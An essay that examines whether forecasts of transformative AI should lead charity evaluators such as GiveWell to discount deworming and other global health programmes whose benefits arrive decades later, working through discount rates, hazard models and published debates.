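# Should short AI timelines discount global health interventions with decades-long payoffs?

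## How charity evaluators count benefits that arrive decades later

Deworming programmes give schoolchildren cheap pills that kill parasitic worms. The pills seldom save lives, and worms rarely cause severe illness. Charity evaluators, which estimate how much good a donation does, value deworming mainly because they expect treated children to earn slightly more as adults. In the usual model, a child who takes the pills in 2026 starts work in about 2034 and earns the extra income until about 2074. Some people now expect artificial intelligence to transform the world economy long before then. If they are right, the extra income may never arrive, may hardly matter because the world is so rich, or may matter more than anyone planned for. The question is whether donors who take this prospect seriously should count the income for less today, and by how much.

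In this debate, transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to its possible arrival dates. Someone with short timelines thinks it is likely to arrive within a few years, or within a decade or two.

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have the most at stake. GiveWell researches global health charities and directs donors' money to those it finds most cost-effective. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The $1 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also runs a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026), written to his family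 and friends by one of the people responsible for that fund, says that AI could transform the world in the coming years. Coefficient Giving therefore funds programmes with 40-year payoffs while employing people who doubt that the world will keep changing as it has over the past 40 years.

### The evidence for higher adult incomes

The claim that deworming children raises their income as adults rests almost wholly on one randomised trial in Kenya, whose first results Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published in 2004. Some schoolchildren received more years of treatment than others, and researchers surveyed both groups about 10, 15 and 20 years later to compare their earnings and consumption. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, by Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, gives the average effect across the three surveys as 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income, a gain of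 about 11.5%.

GiveWell does not believe the gain is that large. Without the trial, its researchers would have guessed about 1%, based on what they know about how worms might affect health and learning. The trial raises their estimate only to about 1.4%, which is 87% below the measured effect. They assume this gain begins eight years after treatment and lasts 40 years. Their caution about the trial result seems right, since the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on happiness, notes that the difference between treated and comparison groups is not statistically significant. But it means the figure in the model depends more on prior judgement than on the Kenyan data.

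Preschool and schooling programmes also cost money now, while their return comes only after the child grows up and is spread over a working life. Founders Pledge's *Education*, a review by a group that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, expresses this return as the percentage increase in adult income for each standard deviation of learning (roughly the distance from the middle of a class to its top sixth). Randomised trials, which have the longest follow-ups and mostly tested preschool programmes in the United States, suggest about 16%. Studies from places like those where the best education charities work suggest 19%. Regressions that compare test scores with adult incomes across many countries give 22%, though *Gatekept*, an essay on GiveWell's reluctance to fund education, objects that such regressions cannot rule out family background or ability as the real cause.

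### GiveWell's 4% rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. A $100 benefit that arrives in 30 years is worth $31 today at a 4% rate, $23 at 5%, and less than $6 at 10%.

GiveWell (2020) arrived at 4% by listing the reasons to discount, putting a percentage on each and adding them up.

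Rising consumption contributes 1.7 points. GiveWell expects the people it helps to grow richer by about 3% a year, and extra consumption does less for a richer person. Utility curvature, written η (eta), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. GiveWell set η at 1.59. Under the standard formula, the welfare from a 10% raise is then multiplied each year by 1.03^(1 − 1.59), or 0.983, a loss of 1.7%.

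Another 0.9 percentage points cover what GiveWell calls compounding non-monetary benefits. Money that arrives early also reduces stress and improves nutrition, and those gains probably build on themselves, which gives earlier income an advantage that income figures don't measure. The researchers chose this number after discussion.

GiveWell's discount rate includes nothing for pure time preference, the wish to have good things sooner simply because they are sooner. GiveWell does not have this preference, though its donors might. Recipients' use of savings accounts and other commitment devices suggests that they would often rather not be impatient.

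The relevant part here is the remaining 1.4 points, which GiveWell calls temporal uncertainty. This is an annual hazard, the chance that an upheaval stops the expected benefit from arriving in a given year if none has done so before. The examples in the 2020 document are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability. The model accounts separately for the chance that the recipient dies first. Over 30 years, a 1.4% annual hazard compounds to about a one-in-three chance.

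The 1.4% is a judgement, as the document states. Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, written for a contest in which GiveWell invited criticism, found a 2018 GiveWell note that put the figure at about 0.5%, based on what its author called "an intuitive feeling". That note already listed "radically different labor markets" among the possible upheavals. Joshi also published a colleague's rough alternative of 2.3%, with 1 percentage point for pandemics, 0.5 each for nuclear war and other conflict, 0.1 for AI and 0.2 for everything else. Over 30 years, annual rates of 0.5%, 1.4% and 2.3% imply a chance of upheaval of about 14%, 34% and 50%. The AI entry comes from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, so it leaves out any AI that transforms the economy and leaves people alive. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a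 post on the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement), asks GiveWell to raise the 1.4% to account for that kind of AI.

GiveWell researcher James Snowden recommended a total discount rate of 4%. His colleague Caitlin McGugan, working independently, preferred 6% but thought 4% reasonable. At 6%, $100 in 30 years would count for $17 today, compared with $31 at 4%.

### What outside reviewers made of it

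GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to review its discount rate in 2023. The researchers spoke with 15 experts and stakeholders and recommended 4.3%. The entire increase comes from the consumption component. They raised expected growth to 3.3% and replaced GiveWell's spreadsheet calculation with the formula (η − 1)*g*, where *g* is the growth rate. With η at 1.59, the component is 0.59 times 3.3%, or about 2.0%.

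They tentatively kept the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty, with low confidence. Their main evidence was that it falls within the 0.1% to 2.3% range that other organisations with links to effective altruism use for existential risk. That range is so wide that falling within it is weak support for any particular figure. Existential risk is also narrower than what GiveWell has in mind, since an economy can change radically without humans going extinct.

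A larger problem is that GiveWell uses an η of 1.59 to set the discount rate but 1 to value income gains. If η is 1 throughout, a given percentage raise is worth the same to rich and poor, so the consumption component of the discount rate falls to zero and the overall rate drops to 2.3%. Rethink Priorities recommended using one value throughout but didn't choose one. The choice between 1 and 1.59 changes the rate by two percentage points, several times the correction Rethink Priorities made, and it would matter even more if AI made growth very fast.

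The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of this review in January 2026. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) endorses the move from 4% to 4.3% but stresses enormous uncertainty about the inputs. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) finds both rates reasonable and distinguishing between them hardly worth the effort, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. Kevin Kuruc wrote the third. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026), an overview of all three, reports agreement on zero pure time preference and disagreement over utility curvature and the discounting of health benefits.

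They also report the criticism that GiveWell's 4% discount rate isn't directly comparable with most institutions' rates, because GiveWell applies it to percentage gains in income, while most institutions discount sums of money. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a fixed sum is a smaller share of income each year, and GiveWell's 4% comes on top of that. Its rate is therefore equivalent to a little over 7% on sums of money (1.03 × 1.04 = 1.071). This is closer to, but still below, the 10% to 12% that Joshi gives for the World Bank and the 10% for J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

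The Unjournal evaluations still use 4% as GiveWell's discount rate, so the 2023 recommendation does not seem to have changed it.

### Which programmes are exposed

A higher discount rate lowers a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness only to the extent that its benefits arrive late. Joshi tested this by changing one cell in a copy of GiveWell's model and recording how each charity's cost-effectiveness changed.

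| Charity | Programme | Change at 5% | Change at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI Foundation | Deworming | −18.5% | −67.8% |
| Sightsavers | Deworming | −18.1% | −66.3% |
| END Fund | Deworming | −17.6% | −64.7% |
| Deworm the World | Deworming | −17.4% | −63.6% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bed nets | −4.8% | −14.3% |
| Malaria Consortium | Seasonal malaria medicine | −3.3% | −8.7% |
| GiveDirectly | Cash transfers | −2.3% | −11.2% |
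| Helen Keller | Vitamin A | −0.1% | +3.4% |

Helen Keller's score can rise with the discount rate because GiveWell scored most charities as multiples of cash transfers, and a higher rate also reduces the value of cash. For deworming, nearly all of the loss comes from the timing of the benefits. An equal yearly gain that starts after eight years and runs for 40 loses 19% of its present value when the rate rises from 4% to 5%, and 67% when it rises to 10%. Adding one percentage point to the annual risk of an event that wipes out all later benefits has the same effect as adding a point to the discount rate, so it reduces a deworming charity's value by a little under a fifth.

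Discounting affects the malaria charities less because most of their value comes from preventing deaths soon after the money is spent. GiveWell did not discount those deaths in 2020, and by 2023 it applied only the temporal uncertainty component of its discount rate to health benefits. Its models also count income, since a child who avoids malaria may earn more later. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, long-term income effects now make up 20% to 30% of the benefits of its top charities, compared with 10% to 40% previously. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives a similar split, with health making up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants. Excluding all long-term income effects would therefore reduce a typical top charity's value by no more than about 30%. When a reader asked GiveWell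 about a discount rate of 10%, it replied that it would not expect its list of top charities to change, though deworming would look worse.

Deworming has become a small part of what GiveWell funds, for reasons unrelated to AI. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell removed deworming from its top charities because it was less certain of it than of the others. GiveWell (2025) recommended a $1.4 million grant to Deworm the World in May 2025 and wrote that it no longer considers deworming a high priority. The grant pays for a final year in Kenya and an exit from Pakistan. In Kenya, the share of children with intestinal worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% a decade later.

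Support continues in four Nigerian states, at an estimated 11 to 15 times the value of cash. Since May 2026, GiveWell's funding bar has been 6 times a benchmark close in value to the old cash one (GiveWell, 2026). If all the programme's value is delayed income with the timing described above, an estimate of 11 falls to 6 at a discount rate of about 7%, and an estimate of 15 falls to 6 at about 9%. The rate would therefore have to rise by roughly three to five percentage points before discounting alone put the programme below the bar. However, GiveWell has not updated the estimate for recent falls in infection, so the true margin may be smaller.

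### Whether the income gain lasts

All of this assumes that the gain holds steady for 40 years. In 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, noticed that it seems to shrink in the Kenyan data. With earnings and consumption combined, the measured effect on log income was 0.234 after 10 years, 0.185 after 15 and 0.066 after 20, a decline of about 12% a year over those 10 years. Extending that decline over a working life cut the estimated total benefit by 60% and put nearly all the deworming charities below GiveWell's bar, which was then 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

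Cohen conceded that GiveWell had given the issue too little weight, but thought the proposed cut was far too large. McGuire and colleagues had applied the decline to an average of all three surveys. If the effect fades, that average understates the effect in the early years, and the calculation should start from a higher point. They accepted this and revised their estimate to a cut of 10% to 30%.

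GiveWell also doubts that the decline is real. The first survey left out farming profits and took place while many participants were still in school, and the large consumption effect at 15 years came from a small sample. In a search he admits was shallow, Cohen found ten other studies of childhood conditions or programmes with repeated income data. Three showed shrinking effects, two showed growing effects and five had mixed results. He gave half the weight to a constant effect of about 1.4%, with a present value of 0.115 in log income, and half to an effect that falls from 1.6% after 10 years to 1.3% after 20, with a present value of 0.093. The average present value is about 10% below the old figure, and GiveWell adopted that cut. Another round of the Kenyan survey, with detailed consumption data, may do more to settle the question than the arguments on either side have.

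The dispute over how quickly deworming's income gains fade matters for AI timelines because AI cannot reduce gains that have already faded by the 2040s. At a 4% discount rate, 53% of deworming's present value arrives 20 or more years after treatment if the effect stays constant. That share falls to 44% if the effect declines by about 2% a year, as GiveWell assumes, and to 13% if it declines by 12% a year. A donor who accepted the 12% decline would have little value from those later years left to discount.

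## The case for discounting delayed benefits more steeply

People who want a steeper discount argue from what the world will be like after transformative AI arrives. In the EA Forum post *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, considers two outcomes. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) comes soon and goes badly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040. If it goes well, nobody will need the help much by then. Both possibilities are reasons for the biologist to give to global health now. They also count against deworming, because a child treated in 2026 would have had only six of the expected 40 years of extra income by 2040.

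Another Forum post, *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, adds a reason that applies even if AI neither kills everyone nor makes everyone rich. Even if deworming raised incomes on top of any gains from AI, and extra money still mattered as people grew richer, the author would be less keen on deworming because nobody can predict what a programme paid for today will do in a world so changed by AI. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, told Robert Wiblin that there is a good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

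Unpredictability lowers an expected benefit only if surprises reduce the benefit on average. This matters for deworming because the estimate relies on healthier children finding better-paid work in an economy like Kenya's over the past 20 years, and a great upheaval seems more likely to break that link than to strengthen it. The retained share is the fraction of a delayed benefit's value that remains once transformative AI has reached the people helped. It is zero if they are dead and close to zero if they already have all they need. In the simplest versions of the argument, it is always zero.

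### Cook's model of fast and slow programmes

Tristan Cook turned this reasoning into a spending model in 2022, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He divided programmes into fast ones, such as pain relief medicine, whose effects end soon after the funding does, and slow ones, such as schooling and animal welfare laws, which go on producing value for years. Cook thought that most of the best programmes were slow. But if a funder knew that AGI was a year away and that slow programmes would achieve nothing after it arrived, all the money should go to fast ones. A funder who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving next year should still spend more on fast programmes than one who gives it a 10% chance.

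The model solves for the best amount to spend on each kind of programme in each year. The funder's money, *M*, changes at the rate d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *f* − *s*, where *r* is the real return on investments, *f* is spending on fast programmes and *s* is spending on slow ones. Fast spending produces all its value at once. Slow spending adds to a stock of past work that yields value every year and shrinks as its effects wear off. Both have diminishing returns, so the tenth million dollars spent in a year does less good than the first. Value counts only if it is produced before AGI arrives, and an ordinary discount rate covers other risks.

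Cook also included a possible one-year warning. If it comes, the funder spends all remaining money on fast programmes, so a higher chance of a warning is a reason to keep some in reserve.

In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run if nothing interrupts either. Investments earn 5%, the other discount rate is 3%, and the chance of a warning is 50%. The best plan funds both kinds of programme. When Cook shortened the timelines to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040 and changed nothing else, the share for fast programmes rose. Some of the fast spending in both examples would be justified even without AI, because the funder has already bought the cheapest slow opportunities. Cook said the model was sensitive to its inputs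 and meant as an illustration, so it is better evidence that shorter timelines favour fast programmes than it is for any particular split.

A commenter, Jackson Wagner, doubted that many global health funders thought AGI likely enough this century to affect these calculations. He wrote that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder convinced that AGI is imminent to pour money into quick welfare gains instead of preparing for the upheaval or trying to influence it. He allowed for exceptions, such as a funder who thinks nothing can be done about AGI. Cook replied "Fair enough", but said that global health work is worthwhile in its own right, that a lot of money is already earmarked for it, and that the idea would become more palatable as AGI drew closer.

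They discussed the subject again in 2025, after ScienceMon felt scolded by the old comment. Wagner explained that he had been thinking of very large funders and said that anyone who gives to effective global health charities is doing something admirable. Cook conceded that dumping money at the last minute is "a bit silly" but defended spending faster than one otherwise would.

Wagner's objection is about whether to fund global health at all. A foundation could accept it and move half its budget to AI safety, but it would still need a discount rate to decide whether deworming or bed nets should get the other half.

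### From an arrival date to a discount rate

Oscar Delaney's *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) asks GiveWell to adopt the forecasts of people who have thought hard about when transformative AI will arrive, or to explain why it expects a later date. Delaney does not claim to know the date himself. GiveWell's 4% discount rate already includes 1.4 percentage points for upheavals of every kind. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) left that figure unchanged, but explains that the researchers spent less time on it than on other parts of the rate because they expected less progress or fewer major changes there.

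If the annual hazard of AI arriving, *h*, is the same every year, the chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. When a forecaster gives even odds of arrival within *n* years, that chance is one half, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*). In August 2022, Cotra gave even odds of arrival by 2040, 18 years away. That implies a hazard of 1 − 0.5^(1/18), or 3.8% a year, which is nearly three times GiveWell's allowance for all upheavals together.

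Delaney could not add the full 3.8 points to GiveWell's 4%, because 1.4 points of that 4% might already partly account for AI. He added the difference between 3.8 and 1.4, which is 2.4 points, rounded up to 3 to allow for wars, pandemics and other dangers. The resulting 7% rate cuts the estimated value of the deworming charities by 45% to 46%. The rounding is a guess, but 7% falls within the possible range of 6.4% to 7.8%. If the 1.4 points were entirely about AI, 3.8 would replace them, the rate would be 6.4%, and deworming would lose about 38% of its value. If none of the 1.4 points were about AI, the rate would be 7.8% and deworming would lose a little over half its value.

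Delaney himself called the constant hazard rate naive. It implied a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2030, while Cotra's estimate at the time was about 15%. The timing of the risk matters when benefits are spread over decades. Delaney thought a proper model would replace the single rate with the probability, for each year, that no major change had happened yet.

The forecasts Delaney used are now out of date. His other source was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), in which 738 machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2059 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This implies an annual hazard of 1.9%, and Delaney took a 5% discount rate as indicative of it. But the survey asked about what machines would be able to do, whether or not anyone used them that way, which is different from asking about transformative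 AI. When the survey was repeated in 2023, the date moved to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A shift of 12 years between surveys of the same profession taken a year apart suggests that a hazard derived from any one round shouldn't be relied on heavily.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how expected timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened abruptly when AI agents began to complete long programming jobs. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Brendan Halstead, one of its three authors, gives a 60% chance by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035, that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. He assumes that only technical limits slow progress. Automated programming at one company is very different from a changed labour market in rural Kenya,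 so a deworming estimate should use the hazard for the people who took the pills.

### How much value the hazard removes

At a 4% discount rate, a programme that yields a benefit of $1 every year from year 8 to year 47, roughly the timing GiveWell assumes for deworming, has a present value of $15.04. If there is also a 5% chance each year of an event that wipes out all later benefits, the benefit in year *t* must be multiplied by 0.95^*t*, which is 0.66 in year 8 and 0.09 in year 47. The present value then falls to $5.45, a loss of 64%.

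If half of each year's value survives the arrival of AI, the loss halves to 32%. In general, the loss equals what it would be if no value survived, multiplied by one minus the share that survives. The table applies this formula to several hazard rates and gives the time by which AI has a 50% chance of having arrived under each.

| Annual hazard | Even odds of arrival within | Loss if nothing is retained | Loss if half is retained |
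|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 20% | 10% |
| 1.9% | 37 years | 33% | 17% |
| 3.8% | 18 years | 54% | 27% |
| 5% | 14 years | 64% | 32% |
| 9% | 7 years | 82% | 41% |
| Even chance of 1% or 9% | 19 years | 51% | 25% |

A donor who is sure of a 3.8% hazard of AI arriving but thinks half the value of deworming would survive should discount it less than a donor who assumes half that hazard and thinks nothing would survive. How much of the income benefit survives AI's arrival matters as much as the date of arrival, but the early posts discussed it far less.

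The last row of the table shows the loss when the donor thinks hazards of 1% and 9% are equally likely. The programme keeps 80% of its value if the hazard is 1% and 18% if it is 9%, so the expected loss is 51%. If the hazard were certain to be 5%, the average of the two, the loss would be 64%. Uncertainty reduces the loss because a 1% hazard preserves decades of income, while a 9% hazard eliminates most of the value early and has little left to reduce after that. Over four-fifths of the programme's remaining expected value comes from the possibility that AI is slow to arrive.

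Delaney had made the same mathematical point about ordinary discount rates in a companion post. GiveWell put its best guess of 4% into the model as though it were certain. But lowering a discount rate adds more value to a distant benefit than raising it by the same number of points takes away, so averaging the benefit's value across the possible rates gives a higher figure than using the average rate. With even odds of 2% and 6%, the programme above is worth about 12% more than at a flat 4%. Delaney thought that modelling this uncertainty better could raise deworming's estimated value by upwards of 10%. The companion post therefore raises the estimate while his other post lowers it, and a donor who accepts the other post's argument should accept this one as well.

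The softening looks large when the mixture of 1% and 9% hazards is compared with a constant 5% hazard, but most people state their timelines as a date. The mixture gives even odds at about 19 years. A constant hazard with the same median date removes 53% of the benefit, only two percentage points more than the mixture. So someone who starts with a median date, as Delaney did, has already allowed for most of the softening.

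Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, argued that current global health projects are unlikely to be the best use of money if they aren't robust to a future transformed by AI. But uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive rules out ignoring all benefits after a cut-off year. One commenter put its probability at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060, and called it "silly" to cut out everything after 2040. Those estimates clearly support the commenter's conclusion, since income due in 2041 would still have an almost 75% chance of arriving in a world without transformative AI.

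With very short timelines, discounting delayed benefits has nearly the same effect as cutting them off. A commenter on *Should global health donors focus on R&D?* gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving in about four years and advised donors to choose bed nets and cash transfers over medical research. That forecast implies a hazard of about 16% a year, which would remove 94% of the value in the example if none were retained after AGI arrived.

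### Spending sooner and choosing faster programmes

Short timelines raise the separate questions of when a funder should spend its money and which programmes it should fund. Cook's model covers both at once, and discussions of it often conflate them.

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and that anything a programme achieves after that is worth nothing. Delaying spending by a year then reduces the expected value of both bed nets and deworming by 5%, so the risk is an equally good reason to hurry with either. If the money would earn 5% while it waited, the two effects roughly cancel, before any allowance for rising costs or other risks. Which programme to fund is a separate question, which depends on how long each takes to pay off after the money is spent. The same 5% annual risk barely reduces the value of a programme whose benefits arrive within months, but it leaves deworming,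 the slower programme, with only 36% of its value.

The largest recent decision in this field was mainly about timing. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the year's commitment would rise from $175 million to $1 billion. The new sum nearly doubles the total Coefficient Giving had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations over a decade. Coefficient Giving increased the commitment mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future, both from Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which provides the funds, and from other donors. If many donors will soon be competing for the same opportunities, each life costs less to save now than it will later. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums.

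Coefficient Giving called progress in AI "a secondary factor" in its decision to spend faster. If transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health giving, and a funder with a fixed amount of money should then spend it faster. Coefficient Giving considers the implications for its global health work "more nuanced" than this, and two of its senior staff, Alexander and Otis, have different AI timelines. Another reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. The main reason was the money expected to be available, much of which depends on the value of some extremely volatile assets that Coefficient Giving does not name. If these include stakes in AI companies, AI has more to do with the main reason than the announcement indicates.

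Nothing in Coefficient Giving's choice of GiveWell favours programmes that pay off quickly. It chose GiveWell because it wanted the last dollar to do about as much good there as in its own grants, and because direct health programmes can absorb money quickly with little extra administration. To spend so much, it halved the return it requires. A dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, down from $2,000. More programmes of every kind now qualify, including slow ones. Its example grants are for vaccination, iron in wheat flour and antibiotics for infants. Much of their benefit comes early, but that is true of most of what GiveWell funds.

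By September, Coefficient Giving no longer cited AI as a reason for the surge. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) again describes the surge as one-off and justifies it by expected future funding and the time charities need to grow. Coefficient Giving also invites proposals for new funds, each with a single manager responsible for one problem, and prefers funds that could use more than $100 million from other donors over the next several years. A funder confident that transformative AI would soon end the need for global health giving would have little reason to build such funds. The $1 billion is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient Giving has adopted short timelines in its global health work, and no evidence of a higher discount rate.

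Coefficient Giving has left the choice of programmes open. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, observed that global health philanthropy "has historically assumed relative continuity with the past" and invited proposals that take transformative AI seriously. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sets aside $10 million to $30 million for these proposals. One suggested project would cost less than $100,000 and work out how cost-effectiveness estimates should change if AI transforms the world, perhaps by giving health a very different weight relative to income.

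Neither question comes up for many people who run programmes. Cook complained in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* that people outside AI safety mostly ignore timelines. Someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation replied that timelines make no difference to the daily work of distributing bed nets efficiently. That position is reasonable for a bed net charity, but not for a deworming charity.

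## The case for a small adjustment, or a different one

A donor can expect transformative AI within 20 years and still doubt that they should halve their estimate of deworming's value. People give very different reasons for this doubt, and some of them conflict.

### Counting only catastrophe

Two entries to GiveWell's contest for critics, published five days apart in the autumn of 2022, used very different figures for AI. Delaney used 3.8% a year, while the table Joshi published had 0.1%. If nothing survives the event, the higher figure reduces the value of the benefits in the earlier deworming example by 54%, and the lower one reduces it by about 2%.

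Most of this gap comes from the choice of event. Delaney counted any arrival of transformative AI, while Joshi's colleague counted only extinction, using Ord's 10% for the century. The two numbers are compatible. Suppose transformative AI has a 3.8% chance of arriving each year, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. It is then almost certain to arrive within a century, and the chance of extinction over that century is about 10%, which is Ord's figure. The risk of extinction starts at 0.38% a year, a tenth of Delaney's figure. The rest of the gap comes from spreading Ord's 10% evenly over 100 years, when short timelines would put most of it in the first few decades. On these assumptions, extinction risk alone reduces the value of the deworming example by about 5%.

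Others have also restricted the hazard to catastrophe. According to *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, most organisations outside effective altruism that allow for such risks consider only death or human extinction. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change used 0.1% a year. Coefficient Giving told the reviewers that it would generally use 0.225% for extinction from all causes over horizons of more than 25 years, though it planned to do more work on the question. That rate would also reduce the value in the deworming example by about 5%.

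But Joshi's table counts only extinction in the AI row, while the other rows include events far short of it. The pandemic row starts from a 2% yearly chance of something like COVID-19 and halves it, because not every such pandemic would undo a programme's benefits. The nuclear row halves a 1.1% chance of an exchange in the same way. If Delaney's 3.8% for AI were halved too, it would become 1.9%, the table's total would rise from 2.3% to 4.1%, and GiveWell's full discount rate would rise from 4% to 6.7%, close to the 7% Delaney proposed. Although the halving is arbitrary, as Joshi's colleague admitted, it is hard to see why the table should count a pandemic from which the world recovers but not a permanent change in the labour market.

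Joel Tan defends a small adjustment on different grounds. He founded CEARCH, a research group that recommends health policies such as limits on salt to prevent hypertension and taxes on sugary drinks to prevent diabetes. CEARCH applies standard discounts for global catastrophes, but Tan is sceptical that AI will wipe out humanity or bring extremely fast growth. He accepts that there might be a theoretical case for discounting income programmes if growth jumped to 10% a year. But he thinks health programmes would be affected much less, and that preventing diseases of affluence would become more cost-effective as people grew richer and more of them developed these diseases.

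However, health benefits can take as long to arrive as income gains. Michael St. Jules, a frequent Forum commenter, expected short timelines to greatly weaken the case for CEARCH's programmes, since laws take time to pass and chronic diseases take years to respond. Vasco Grilo, another Forum writer, then calculated from CEARCH's model of sugary drink taxes that less than 4% of the benefit comes in the first ten years. Tan's point about affluence also depends on incomes growing faster than medicine improves. An AI boom that made poor countries rich might also bring them cheap treatments for hypertension and diabetes.

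### Slow and uneven effects

Delaney's 3.8% is the chance that AI arrives somewhere, not the chance that it changes what a deworming recipient in Kenya can earn. St. Jules argued in the comments on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that if AI doesn't cause extinction, it could be years before the poorest countries feel much effect. Delaney agreed that this weakened his conclusion, since he had been picturing a quick move to either collapse or economic growth of at least 20% a year. Another commenter, RobertM, thought the delay would change the discount rate very little unless people meant different things by "transformative" or were very pessimistic about how soon certain scientific problems would be solved.

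The size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. The deworming example loses the following amounts if AI has a 3.8% chance of arriving each year and none of the benefit remains once AI reaches the recipients.

| Delay between AI's arrival and its effect on recipients | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 5 years | 45% |
| 10 years | 34% |
| 20 years | 17% |

A ten-year delay before AI-driven economic change reaches poor countries would raise the estimated value of deworming about as much as halving the hazard. RobertM's reply therefore holds if the delay is a year or two, but not if it is a decade. The history of how fast technologies reach poor countries is direct evidence about which is more likely. The delay wouldn't protect anyone from extinction, so it reduces only the part of the discount that comes from economic change.

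In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a colleague at Rethink Priorities who posts as arvomm made a broader case against the idea that AI makes work on other causes useless. They doubt that the AI revolution will be a single event that shapes everything after it. They expect many changes that happen at different times in different places and vary with local conditions. Research on healthcare infrastructure in a poor country would probably be wasted if AI transformed that country next year, but could still be extremely effective if the change took 20 years.

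Clatterbuck and arvomm also distinguish between inventing a solution and getting it to people. Excellent HIV treatments already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure that delivered them, and an estimated 14 million people will die as a result between 2025 and 2030. If an AI designed a perfect malaria drug, someone would still have to pay for it and distribute it. They do think malaria is one of the easier cases, since no industry has an interest in using AI to keep the disease going. They also warn against confident forecasts, citing Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or world government. One bad forecast about nuclear weapons isn't much evidence about AI, but it is a fair reason to give some weight to a slower transition.

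This argument supports some global health programmes more than others. Clatterbuck and arvomm themselves write that the longer a project takes to produce results, the more uncertainty compounds and the more likely AI is to undermine the project. The HIV example is about delivery, and deworming charities will have delivered their pills long before the dates most forecasts give for transformative AI. It is uncertain whether a slightly healthier childhood will still raise earnings in the 2050s, and obstacles to distributing medicine have little bearing on that.

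A commenter suggested replacing "useless" with the more moderate claim that AI cuts the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50% to 90%. Work against factory farming that kept 30% of its value might still deserve less money than before. For deworming, the suggested range covers a wide span of AI timelines. If benefits that come after AI arrives have no value, a 50% loss corresponds to even odds of AI within about 21 years, and a 90% loss to even odds within five.

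Clatterbuck and arvomm agreed that AI could take "chunks out of the expected value of lots of projects". They rejected a standard percentage discount because AI might also increase a project's value, by making a problem worse or raising the stakes of decisions people make now. For example, they argued that restricting the ingredients for biological weapons matters more once AI has spread the knowledge of how to make them. Another commenter doubted that such cases are common, and thought an idea that looked great before anyone considered AI would seldom look much better afterwards. None of the examples in the exchange was a programme to raise incomes. Clatterbuck and arvomm are right to demand case-by-case estimates, but for deworming, anyone who thinks AI would increase the value of the extra income still has to show why.

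### What happens to a life already saved

The problem does not seem to apply to bed nets at all, because their benefits come within a few years. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar transcript, explains that campaigns typically hand out nets every three years and that coverage is fairly low by the second or third year. A commenter on Clatterbuck and arvomm's essay concluded that AI should not affect anyone's willingness to fund nets unless it changes things within about four years.

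A bed net can prevent a child's death from malaria in 2027, but the years of life the child gains extend into the 2080s, and AI could affect those years. Joshi criticized GiveWell in 2022 for applying temporal uncertainty to later income but not to lives saved, although dying in a catastrophe five years after being saved is plainly worse than living a full life. Joshi proposed estimating each age group's remaining life expectancy and adjusting it for the risk of catastrophe, but suspected that the effect might be immaterial.

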